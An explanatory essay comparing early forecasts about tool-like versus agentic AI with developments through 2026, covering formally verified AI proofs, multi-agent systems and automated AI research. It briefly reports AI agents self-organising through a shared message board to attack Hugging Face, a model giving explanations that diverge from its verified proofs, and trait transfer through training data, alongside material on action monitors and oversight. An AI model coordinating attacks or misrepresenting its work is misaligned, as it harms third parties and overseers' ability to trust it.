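Karnofsky's side had its best reply in mathematics. Finding a proof can take decades, but a computer can check a finished proof step by step if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why, so a user doesn't need to trust the adviser.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) that the correctness of its model's research-level proofs was hard to establish without expert review. By August, according to Quartz (2026), the company had published Astra's solutions to ten problems, each open for at least a decade, with computer-checkable proofs of all ten in Lean. None of the proofs used "sorry", the Lean keyword that lets an author skip a step.

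On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems. Only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, which a computer can check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

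They did. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised fourteen more. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a tiny share, but it is a minimum, since few people have read most of the collection. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to prove correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his own field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)

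Formal checking need not take long. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the same model's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, took 88 hours to find and 17 to formalise and verify. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

A verified result can still come with an unreliable explanation. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave Astra a deliberately faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to write the same argument in Lean.

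```
faulty proof:   x³ - x² - x + 1 = (x - 1)(x + 1)²
correct:        x³ - x² - x + 1 = (x - 1)²(x + 1)
```

The faulty factorisation gives −1 at *x* = 0, where the true value is 1. Astra returned a Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted it. The statement was true and the formal proof was valid, but the written argument was still wrong.

They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one lemma, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five, which makes it a weaker result. Elsewhere the two use different arguments altogether. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that Lean has confirmed the theorem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*

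Proofs that are hard to follow are a serious problem for mathematicians, who read them to learn methods they can use again, but matter little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, though Hector Pasten in Chile thought the ones he saw cited other people's work better than before. Hindustan Times also reports that OpenAI is withholding a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, while five physicists check whether it is correct.

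These are Yudkowsky's two examples in a new form. Lean deals with the DNA problem, where nobody can check the answer, when people can state exactly what they want to know. It helps much less with the chess problem, where the answer is true but the reasons are too long or too strange to follow. Lean can't check most advice. No program can certify that a patient should have an operation or that a business plan is sound, and flattery and persuasion do the most harm on such questions. Yudkowsky's claim that reporting is itself a hard problem held up.

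## Did the most capable systems arrive as unified agents or as services?

Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Gwern mostly argued about what an advanced system would do with its answers. In 2019 Drexler questioned whether advanced AI would be a single system. He expected general ability to come from many AI services that each do a bounded job, and he titled a chapter of his report "AGI agents offer no compelling value".

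### General ability without a general agent

Drexler started from what people want from AI. Translating a contract, designing a bridge and finding a tumour on a scan require three different abilities. A single agent that did all three would need all three abilities, and combining them would not make any of them easier to build. If the user needs a fourth ability, somebody has to develop it, but AI can increasingly provide development as a service too. Drexler argued that a collection of services that can add any new service on request already amounts to general intelligence, even if no single service is general.

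A service can still draw on broad knowledge. A translation system only translates, but it may need wide knowledge of the world to choose the right word, and developers already trained such systems on open-ended text. Some readers took Drexler to be predicting narrow AI because they assumed that a system with a narrow job must have narrow knowledge.

Drexler expected developers to build broad systems by assembling parts. A self-driving car that can hold a conversation needs vision, planning and speech recognition, and he thought engineers would develop these separately and then connect them. With separate parts, people can also have one system check another or make several compete for the same job. Critics had told him that developing so many parts would be expensive. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written by a sceptic who had discussed the model with Drexler and revised the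 summary after his comments, describes the forecast as bounded services arriving before any single open-ended agent.

Drexler wrote that a complete set of services would include one that coordinates the others and gives the user a seamless interface, so that the whole behaves much as people imagine a well-behaved AGI agent would. This makes his model difficult to refute, because an assistant that seems able to do anything could be evidence for either services or a unified agent. Distinguishing the two requires looking at how developers built the assistant and how it behaves between tasks.

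### The case for one agent

Drexler argued against a view he associated with most earlier writing on superintelligence, including Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's. In this view, a single system learns, plans and acts with one consistent set of aims, and may improve itself. Its defenders assumed that an AGI could copy itself, and expected the copies to cooperate so closely that "one agent" would describe them better than "a society".

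The best argument for unified agents is that one system can keep a whole situation in view. A commenter on Drexler's later review of his report argued that in war, an AI that sees every front and makes all the decisions can act sooner than a set of services that must pass reports and proposals to one another, and that its moves on different fronts will fit together. Another commenter thought services would do everything the productive economy needs, but that an individual who wants more money would pay a lot for an agent that earns it unsupervised. Drexler's report describes such money-maximisers as a particularly difficult problem.

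Other commenters replied that engineers could not approve a system that keeps changing itself, because the delivered product would differ from the one they tested. They also argued that officers would rather have a cheap swarm of drones than the most intelligent robot dog possible, and that if everyone owned a money-making agent, the agents would compete away one another's profits. These are good reasons to expect caution from a normal buyer in peacetime, but they are less convincing for a government that thinks it is losing a war.

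"Unified" covers several properties, and a system can have some without the others.

| Part of "unified" | What the services picture suggests | What the one-agent picture suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | Many specialised systems, developed separately | One general model, or very few |
| Values | Different services have different aims | Every copy has the same aims |
| Memory | Each service knows what its job requires | The copies know the same things |
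| Persistence | A service stops when its job is done | The agent carries its aims from job to job |
| Coordination | People and ordinary software direct the services | The copies organise themselves |
| Ownership | One owner or many | One project gets far ahead of the rest |

### What Drexler conceded in 2023

OpenAI published its GPT-2 paper a month after Drexler's report came out. In 2023, after GPT-4's release, Drexler reviewed the report section by section. He thought its abstract model fitted the new reality quite well, although the technology was very different from anything he had anticipated.

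He admitted he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, one general technology was doing many jobs. He thought this refined his view without undermining it, because a developer can adapt a general model to a focused role with a prompt or a little extra training, which is much easier than building a specialised system from scratch.

Drexler conceded more on complexity. The report had argued that an AGI agent would be more complicated than a set of services, since its makers would have to fit many functions into one system. Language models had shown how one system can have broad abilities, and he wrote that this undercut his argument "significantly (but not decisively)". He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed. He still saw less value in them than in services, but considered it likely that someone would build them.

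He knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than an equally capable set of task-focused ones. He attributed the continued interest in such agents to inertia, bragging rights and the habit of picturing AI as a person. One commenter objected that he had left out the main argument. If others are going to build such agents anyway, because they are powerful and profitable, defenders may need agents that can react equally fast.

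The review is unusually candid, but it also shows that the services model is compatible with a wide range of outcomes. Specialised systems would have confirmed it, and Drexler found that a general model working in focused roles was consistent with it too. Only a general agent that people leave running with open-ended aims would clearly contradict it.

### Millions of AIs, or three?

In the same year Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studies AI trends, argued that Drexler had left out what people now call foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses. Barnett had read the report as saying that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, though he allowed that Drexler might not have meant this. Separate training made sense when budgets were small in 2018, but it would waste enormous sums at 2023 budgets.

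He illustrated the waste with invented prices. Suppose automating any one task with its own model costs $1 trillion. Alternatively, a developer can spend $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion to adapt it to each task. In billions of dollars, for *n* tasks:

```
separate models:   1,000 × n
one shared model:  999 + n

n = 1:      1,000  against  1,000
n = 100:  100,000  against  1,099
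```

For a single task the two approaches cost the same, but for a hundred tasks the shared model is about 91 times cheaper. Barnett concluded that automation could arrive all at once once the general model exists, that only a few firms could afford to compete, and that a flaw in the shared model could appear in everything built on it. He still expected some specialisation, because a general model costs more to run. Translation doesn't require all the knowledge a chief executive needs, so developers would shrink the model to fit the job.

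Barnett nevertheless credited Drexler with foreseeing millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unified entity. Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments, arguing that the number of copies proved nothing because everyone had expected AGIs to be copied. The copies of GPT-4, he wrote, had the same memories from training, received the same upgrades and, apart from what a prompt might add, had the same values. Kokotajlo thought that he, an ordinary human, had more internal factions and power struggles than ChatGPT, and people readily call a human one agent. Drexler had described a modular world like today's software market, but Kokotajlo wrote that the actual result was three big labs with three big models.

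Barnett replied that GPT-4 was more general than earlier systems but no more unified. He said it did not plot with other copies of itself to reach long-term goals, and was a bounded service of exactly the kind Drexler had described. If a later GPT took over the world, he expected millions of copies to do it as a coalition. He said any answer about whether copies would split into factions was speculation, because nobody had yet watched groups of GPT-4s coordinate. Kokotajlo suggested making some bets and looking again in two years.

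Kokotajlo and Barnett were talking about different aspects of "unified". Kokotajlo meant that a model's copies hardly differed from one another, and Barnett meant that they did not act together. Both statements were true of GPT-4. Kokotajlo later told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview why he thinks the sameness matters. If one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, he said, there are "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything.

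### "Have become dominant"

By January 2026 Drexler was more confident. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his summary of 27 articles written over two years, reports that compound systems with many components "have become dominant" and that orchestration, or dividing work among those components, is now central. He describes the state of the art as "a pool of resources, not a creature". He says he anticipated this direction, a claim others can check against events, though he also says his work is "not an exercise in prediction".

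In *My agents are working. Are yours?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark credits Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as many improving, interacting services rather than one inscrutable agent. Clark also describes his own pool of AI resources. He set several research agents to work while at a coffee shop, then went hiking while they read thousands of papers. Each report would have taken him about a week. He was planning "lieutenant agents" to hand out more work while he slept.

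Drexler's evidence for "dominant" is weaker. His footnote cites a February 2024 post in which the Berkeley AI research group said the best results increasingly come from compound systems. The post predates most of the agents whose results could test that claim. "Component" is also a loose word. A chatbot that can call a search engine and a calculator is a compound system, and so is a language model inside any scaffold. By that standard, the claim is true of nearly every AI product, and would be even if one general model did all the reasoning.

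The two pictures differ in whether the components that think are different systems or the same model used several times. Drexler's own article is a small example of the latter. He had Claude pick out and summarise the core of his earlier articles, then steered the revisions and edited the result. Claude did one focused job and Drexler decided what to keep, which is close to what he recommends, although Claude is a general model rather than a specialist.

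### One agent or a team?

In a multi-agent system, a lead agent typically splits a job among subagents, each with its own prompt and context (the text a model can see at one time). Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one that answers research questions. The lead agent writes a plan and saves it outside its context, because a long job would otherwise push the plan out of view. It then starts several subagents that search in parallel, reads their reports, and decides whether to start more. At the end, another agent matches each claim with a source.

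The system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 on Anthropic's internal test. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system divided the companies among its subagents, while the single agent searched them one at a time and failed. Willison, who had doubted that such systems were worth the trouble, said the report had convinced him.

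The team also used far more computation. Anthropic found that single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and teams about 15 times as many. If those averages held on the test, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent to score 90% higher. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, token use accounted for 80% of the variation in scores. Some of a team's advantage may therefore come from applying more computation to one job, since no single agent can hold that much text in its context.

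Some early versions started 50 subagents for a simple question. In one case, the lead agent's instructions were vague, and one subagent researched the 2021 car chip shortage while two others both covered 2025 supply chains. Subagents could not coordinate with one another, and the lead agent could not redirect them while they worked. Anthropic advised against using teams of agents for most programming because the parts of a job depend too much on one another.

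*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. It gave both the same tools, prompts and total number of steps to separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra computation. In some teams, the agents worked independently and a program combined their answers. In others, the agents debated, a coordinator directed them, or both.

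| Kind of task | Best team, compared with one agent | Worst team, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on websites | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work with many software tools | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line jobs | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing bugs in real software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

On equal budgets, the best team gained only 9.2% at finding information online, a task similar to Anthropic's. The tests differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the smaller figure fits the suspicion that extra tokens explained much of Anthropic's gain. Teams can still have a real advantage in financial analysis, where one agent can read company filings while another follows the news, and neither has to wait for the other.

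In the Minecraft task, a single agent made a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks of diorite into place and crafting the wall. A coordinated team had one agent research the recipe, a second check an inventory that everybody could already see, and a third do the crafting. Only the crafting was necessary, and the messages about the other two jobs used up steps.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. A simple model shows why there might be such a limit. Suppose a team rescues a share *r* of the jobs that one agent would fail and spoils a share *s* of the jobs it would have finished. If one agent succeeds with probability *p*:

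```
team's success = p + r × (1 - p) - s × p
team wins if:    p < r / (r + s)
```

If a team rescues 9% of a single agent's failures and spoils 11% of its successes, the team does better only when the single agent's success rate is below 45%. If a new model raises that rate from 40% to 60%, the same team goes from a gain of 1 percentage point to a loss of 3, because there are fewer failures to rescue and more successes to spoil. On this reasoning, better models should push developers towards single agents on any given task and leave teams for jobs that are still too hard for one agent.

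The 45% limit is only a rough guide. Single agents succeeded on 62.9% of the office tasks, yet the best team did slightly better. The study's statistical model accounted for only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it picked the best arrangement for 87% of the cases held back to test it. The software tests used just 20 tasks each. Later models have overtaken the strongest ones in the study, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

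The researchers also estimated that agents working independently, with nobody checking their work, amplified errors 17.2-fold, and that a coordinator cut this to 4.4-fold. But these figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, and the teams actually failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The comparison between independent and coordinated teams still favours Drexler's advice to build checking into a system's structure.

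Teams of agents also seem to help only when the underlying model is capable enough. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested four arrangements, from one agent up to seven, on command-line tasks with a stronger and a weaker model. Larger teams were more accurate only when the model was good enough, and cost rose roughly in proportion to team size. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate level of complexity. Even then, of the tasks a system solved, it solved fewer than half consistently from run to run, which would be a serious fault in a service people relied on.

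These results matter to businesses choosing how to arrange their agents, but they are weaker evidence in the argument between Drexler and his critics than they seem. A team of Claudes is not a collection of separately developed specialists, and a single Claude that fixes a bug and stops is not an AGI agent. The results most clearly show that keeping everything in one context helps when each step depends on the last, as defenders of the one-agent picture had said.

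### Number of models, values and memory

Drexler was wrong about the number of models. The broadest abilities come from a handful of general models, each from a different company. Specialized models still lead in some fields, as AlphaFold does in protein structure prediction, but nobody has combined them into a system with the range of GPT-6 Astra or Claude.

Mathematics shows how much the border between general and specialised systems has moved. Clark describes a proof that mathematicians built with Google's general model Gemini and an unpublished system specialised for mathematics, nicknamed FullProof. They singled out FullProof's proofs as very accomplished. OpenAI's Astra, which is not a mathematics specialist, has since solved ten long-open problems. Without a test of FullProof and Astra on the same problems, nobody can say which approach is better. The mathematicians describe FullProof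 as related to Gemini, so it may be the kind of specialist Barnett expected, adapted from a general model.

Some products do combine several models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model. Anthropic's research system used a large model to direct smaller ones. Both arrangements save money, as Barnett predicted specialisation would. But the models differ mainly in size and in how long they reason, and each can answer questions about law, cooking or physics.

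It is unclear whether the copies share values. They start with the same training, so any difference between them must come from their prompts, what they have read during the job, or chance. In the Bun port, some copies of Claude caught mistakes that other copies had made. This shows that prompts can get identical models to check one another's work, but not that the models would disagree about something they had all learned to do wrong. In his 2026 article, Drexler relies on competing systems, critics and monitors with different training to prevent collusion. A developer that fills every role with its own model lacks that difference in training. One commenter on Barnett's post, discussing AI in an army, wanted several independently built systems so that they wouldn't all fail together, the way engineers design backups.

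On memory, both sides were partly right. Copies of a model share what they learned in training, as Kokotajlo said, but during a job each subagent sees only its own context. Drexler had also predicted the shared learning. His 2019 example was self-driving cars, where cars that learned alone could not compete with a fleet that pooled its experience. A thousand cars gather a given amount of experience in a thousandth of the time, and if engineers fix each new error promptly, any one car has at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the car that encounters it.

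His forecast of central training held up for language models, which companies train once and then copy millions of times. But it fits poorly with the rest of his account, because the economies that make it worthwhile to pool learning across cars also make it worthwhile to pool learning across tasks. The result is a few general models, each with identical copies.

### Persistence, coordination and ownership

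Drexler's view of persistence has held up so far. Most agents take a job and stop when they finish or fail, and the notes some of them keep don't change the underlying model. Nobody has shown an AGI agent in his sense, one that rewrites itself while pursuing broad goals. This could change fairly soon. Clark expects agents that are guided by a general impression of his personality and goals and work "increasingly of their own free will". Such an agent, if left running for months, would be much closer to what Drexler thought people would have little reason to build.

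The evidence on coordination is mixed. In commercial products, people or a lead agent assign the work, as Drexler expected. In July 2026, though, about 700 of 1,200 OpenAI agents organised themselves for the attack on Hugging Face. In 2023, Barnett could still say that nobody had seen copies coordinate in this way, which is no longer true. Kokotajlo had expected copies to work together without splitting into factions. Most of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model, though a few agents refused to take part.

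In his 2019 report, Drexler warned that connected services might develop unintended and risky agent-like behaviour, and he called for more study of how to prevent this. The OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on separate tasks, but a shared message board was enough to connect them. His warning therefore held up, but his expectation that people would stay in charge of coordination did so only partly.

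Ownership is the weakest evidence about who was right. No single project has left the rest behind, which counts against the oldest version of the one-agent picture. But a few companies make all the leading models, as Barnett's arithmetic suggests. A commenter who had talked to Drexler remembered him saying that the whole ecosystem of services could fit on one floor of DeepMind's building, so he had not predicted that ownership would be widely spread. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, by a sympathetic reader, notes that he says little about the trend towards models that only a few players can afford, or about when people would want agents even if powerful services were available.

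That second omission bears on Drexler's claim that AGI agents offer "no compelling value". General models proved valuable because their makers can spread the cost over thousands of uses. Agents that do an hour's work unsupervised are valuable too, and programmers pay for them. Neither is an AGI agent in Drexler's sense, and nobody can observe how much people would pay for an agent with open-ended aims until someone sells one.

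His main forecast, that general capability would arrive as many services and AGI agents would follow later, partly held up. The order has been right so far, because companies sell their most capable systems by the task and no self-rewriting agent with a broad mandate leads the field. But he was wrong about where the generality would come from. It came from single models, which developers then used in many roles, so the step from today's services to the agent he expected later is much shorter.

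## Was AI research automated by tools or by agents?

One of the services Drexler had in mind was the development of new AI. He reasoned that if AI can come to automate any human task, it can automate the tasks that make up AI research, and each improvement can then speed up the next. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also expected AI to help improve AI, but the three disagreed about what kind of system would do it and what would follow.

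Yudkowsky thought that a smarter-than-human oracle would probably have to improve itself. Drexler expected AI to improve through automated research and development, without any system modifying itself. In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky wrote that a tool-like general AI would probably help so much with building safe AI that it would make all earlier theory on the subject moot.

### Two ways for AI to improve AI

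Early writers on the subject usually imagined a program that reads its own code, writes a better version and runs that version in place of the old one. The new version would keep the old one's aims and do the next round of editing a little better. Nobody would have to look at the code between rounds.

A company that trains language models works differently, even if AI does most of the labour:

1. People decide what the next model should be better at and how much computing power to spend on it.
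2. Copies of the current model write training code, build practice tasks, run small experiments and report the results.
3. People, with help from automated reviewers, decide which changes go into the training run.
4. The training run produces a new model, which is a separate file of numbers. The old model stays exactly as it was.
5. People test the new model. If they approve it, its copies do step 2 the next time.

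If the new model turns out badly, the company can discard it and keep the old one. Drexler had other reasons for expecting this arrangement. Designing a chip and building a benchmark are loosely connected jobs, and neither needs a system that can do everything. A central process can pool the experience of many copies, as in his example of self-driving cars. And any developer with a system capable of improving itself would already have weaker versions of it, and would naturally have used them in its research.

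The difference between the two arrangements depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. Drexler wrote that "self modification" is a natural name for the process when new code automatically replaces the old and it is convenient to treat the process as internal to the system. If a company took people out of steps 1, 3 and 5, its laboratory as a whole would be improving itself, even though no individual model in it edited itself.

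One model's traits can also pass to the next through training data. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues had a model that favoured owls write lists containing only numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to favour owls too, though the effect generally disappeared when the two models had different base models. A laboratory that trains its next model on text from the current one may therefore pass on traits unintentionally.

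Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube example supports Drexler's position more than his own. People learned to solve any position in 20 moves by inventing an algorithm and running it on computers, and *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* acknowledges that they did this "without being self-modifying". A language model that writes and runs a program likewise exceeds its own limits without modifying itself.

### When Claude began to run code

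Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) comes close to comparing tools with agents inside one company. From 2023 to 2025, Anthropic's staff copied short pieces of code from chatbots into their editors. Those chatbots were tools by Karnofsky's definition. In 2025 Claude began editing and running code itself, and agents now work for hours and delegate jobs to other agents.

The amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as agents worked alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

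On this measure the tools had no visible effect, while the agents had a large one. The comparison is imperfect because the models also became more capable over the same years, and because a chatbot that explains an error message may save an hour without adding a line of code. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

Anthropic also says that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers lines in production that the company can trace to Claude. Its leaders have quoted 90% or more, but those figures include scripts and experimental code. Neither percentage measures how much of the research Claude did, because an engineer may spend all day deciding what to build and checking the result without writing any of the code.

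In March, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its best model than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February risk report, cited METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought the report's argument missed the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before anyone fully automates it.

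Anthropic runs a better-controlled test on each new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of the gain depends on how wasteful the starting code is, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs will become 52 times cheaper. But the test was the same each time, so it shows how quickly models improved at a job when people set the goal and the scoring.

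### Who decides what to try next?

In 2019 automated systems could already search for better network designs, but only among possibilities that people had defined. Drexler expected the choice of what to search, and the most fundamental new ideas, to depend on human insight "for some time to come". He thought people would gradually move from doing the technical work to describing tasks and evaluating results.

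Anthropic looked for signs that this human advantage was shrinking. It picked 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various Claude models only what had happened up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and its best in April 2026 won 64%.

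Since Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher went wrong, it also tried 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong. There the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose that researchers go wrong in a share *q* of all such moments:

```
model's overall win rate = 0.64 × q + 0.20 × (1 - q)
model wins at least half if q ≥ 0.68
```

On these figures, the model would be the better guide overall only if researchers were wrong about two-thirds of the time. They are presumably wrong much less often, so a model that does better in the cases where they made mistakes is still a poor replacement for their judgment.

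In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index uses a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

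Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic made the measurement itself from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of standard methods. The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change. If many tasks were just below the line between AL3 and AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all across it.

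The index helps to interpret the 80% figure for code. If Claude wrote that share in May but led only a quarter of the work in August, much of the code must have come from projects that people were still directing closely.

People can direct the work with little supervision of each step. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Raj reports that an automated monitor checked every action before the agents could carry it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. It examined more than a billion decisions in a month, so it blocked at least 21,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

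Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to its employees' access, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. By November it had begun working with some of them. These evaluators could check figures that so far only Anthropic has vouched for.

### Can AI do the safety research?

The most relevant evidence for Karnofsky's claim about safety is an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026. Anthropic had Claude-powered agents work on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise machines smarter than they are. Researchers usually train the stronger model on examples labeled by the weaker one, which makes some mistakes. Ideally, the stronger model learns the task without copying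 those mistakes.

The score is the share of a gap that a method closes:

```
gap recovered = (method's result - floor) / (ceiling - floor)
```

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would recover half the gap.

The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with other agents working in parallel, and tried again. Anthropic reports that they recovered 97% of the gap over 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful role was to set the direction.

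The agents recovered about four times as much of the gap as the two researchers, but they also worked about ten times as long, assuming each researcher worked a 40-hour week. Per hour, the researchers recovered about 0.29 percentage points of the gap and the agents about 0.12. This hourly comparison is unfair to the agents, since the last part of a gap is usually the hardest to close, but the researchers might have got much further with ten weeks. Agents can also work in parallel, and at about $22 an hour their computing power cost less than a researcher's time.

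People had also chosen a problem with a numerical score, which suits agents that can try something, read the result and try again. Many questions about AI safety have no such score. It is hard to score whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has thought to test, for example. The agents' result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so their methods may have suited the small models better than the general problem.

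Karnofsky's claim is therefore undecided. He was writing about a tool with general intelligence, but these agents worked on one problem that people had defined for them. The agents have not made earlier safety research moot, since their problem came out of it. Companies also have not put most of their automated research into safety. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. Anthropic regards both figures as conservative, and some safety research needs more human thought than computing power.

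The Singularity Institute's theory lost much of its influence because developers built AI by training large networks, which the theory had hardly anticipated, and not because they built tools. In 2024 the institute, by then called MIRI, put policy and communications ahead of its technical research. Yudkowsky had argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that the theory would still be useful even if tools were the best design. He compared Karnofsky's view to thinking that someone who optimises sales for an orange company could not do it for a banana company. That comparison is still partly right, because the weak-supervisor problem arises whether the stronger system gives advice or acts.

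### Does the loop speed itself up?

Even if AI does more of the research, progress need not accelerate, because good ideas may get harder to find. Suppose it takes 12 months to make AI software twice as good, and that software twice as good does twice as much research. If the next doubling takes *k* times as much work, then:

```
time for next doubling = time for last doubling × k / 2

k = 1.5:   12,  9,  6.8,  5.1 months ...   (speeds up)
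k = 3:     12, 18, 27,   40.5 months ...   (slows down)
```

The loop sustains itself only if *k* is less than 2. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued from the history of several kinds of software that the gains could well outpace the growing difficulty. But this calculation assumes that research needs only software. Experiments also need chips, and doubling the number of AI researchers doesn't double the number of chips. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how far research labour can replace computing power at the leading AI companies, using two reasonable versions of their model. Labour could replace chips quite easily in one version and hardly at all in the other.

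People also limit the loop. If they must do even 5% of the work at their old speed, Amdahl's law caps the total speedup at twentyfold. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck, and staff working with Claude now produce far more ideas than the company can pursue. Anthropic also notes that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every four months, rather than every seven as before. The early stages of a self-sustaining loop would look like this, but higher spending and more reinforcement learning could produce the same change. None of these figures measures how much sooner a model arrived because its predecessor helped build it.

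In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legal "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds its own successors without people. Anthropic says AI has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

Yudkowsky's claim is undecided because nobody has built a general planner smarter than humanity, with or without self-improvement. If "self-improvement" includes a laboratory using its models to help train their successors, he may well be right, because earlier models already helped train the strongest models of 2026. If it means a system that rewrites itself, the leading developers have made substantial progress without one.

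Drexler's claim that AI research could be automated without a self-improving machine has held up. The research has become much more automated, and the models that do it stay fixed while people train and test their successors. Drexler pictured a range of specialised tools doing this work, but most of it has gone to thousands of copies of one general model, acting as agents by Karnofsky's definition. People still direct the process these agents work in. The test of Drexler's view will come if companies also let the agents choose the research goals and approve the next model, because a laboratory would then differ little from a self-improving machine.
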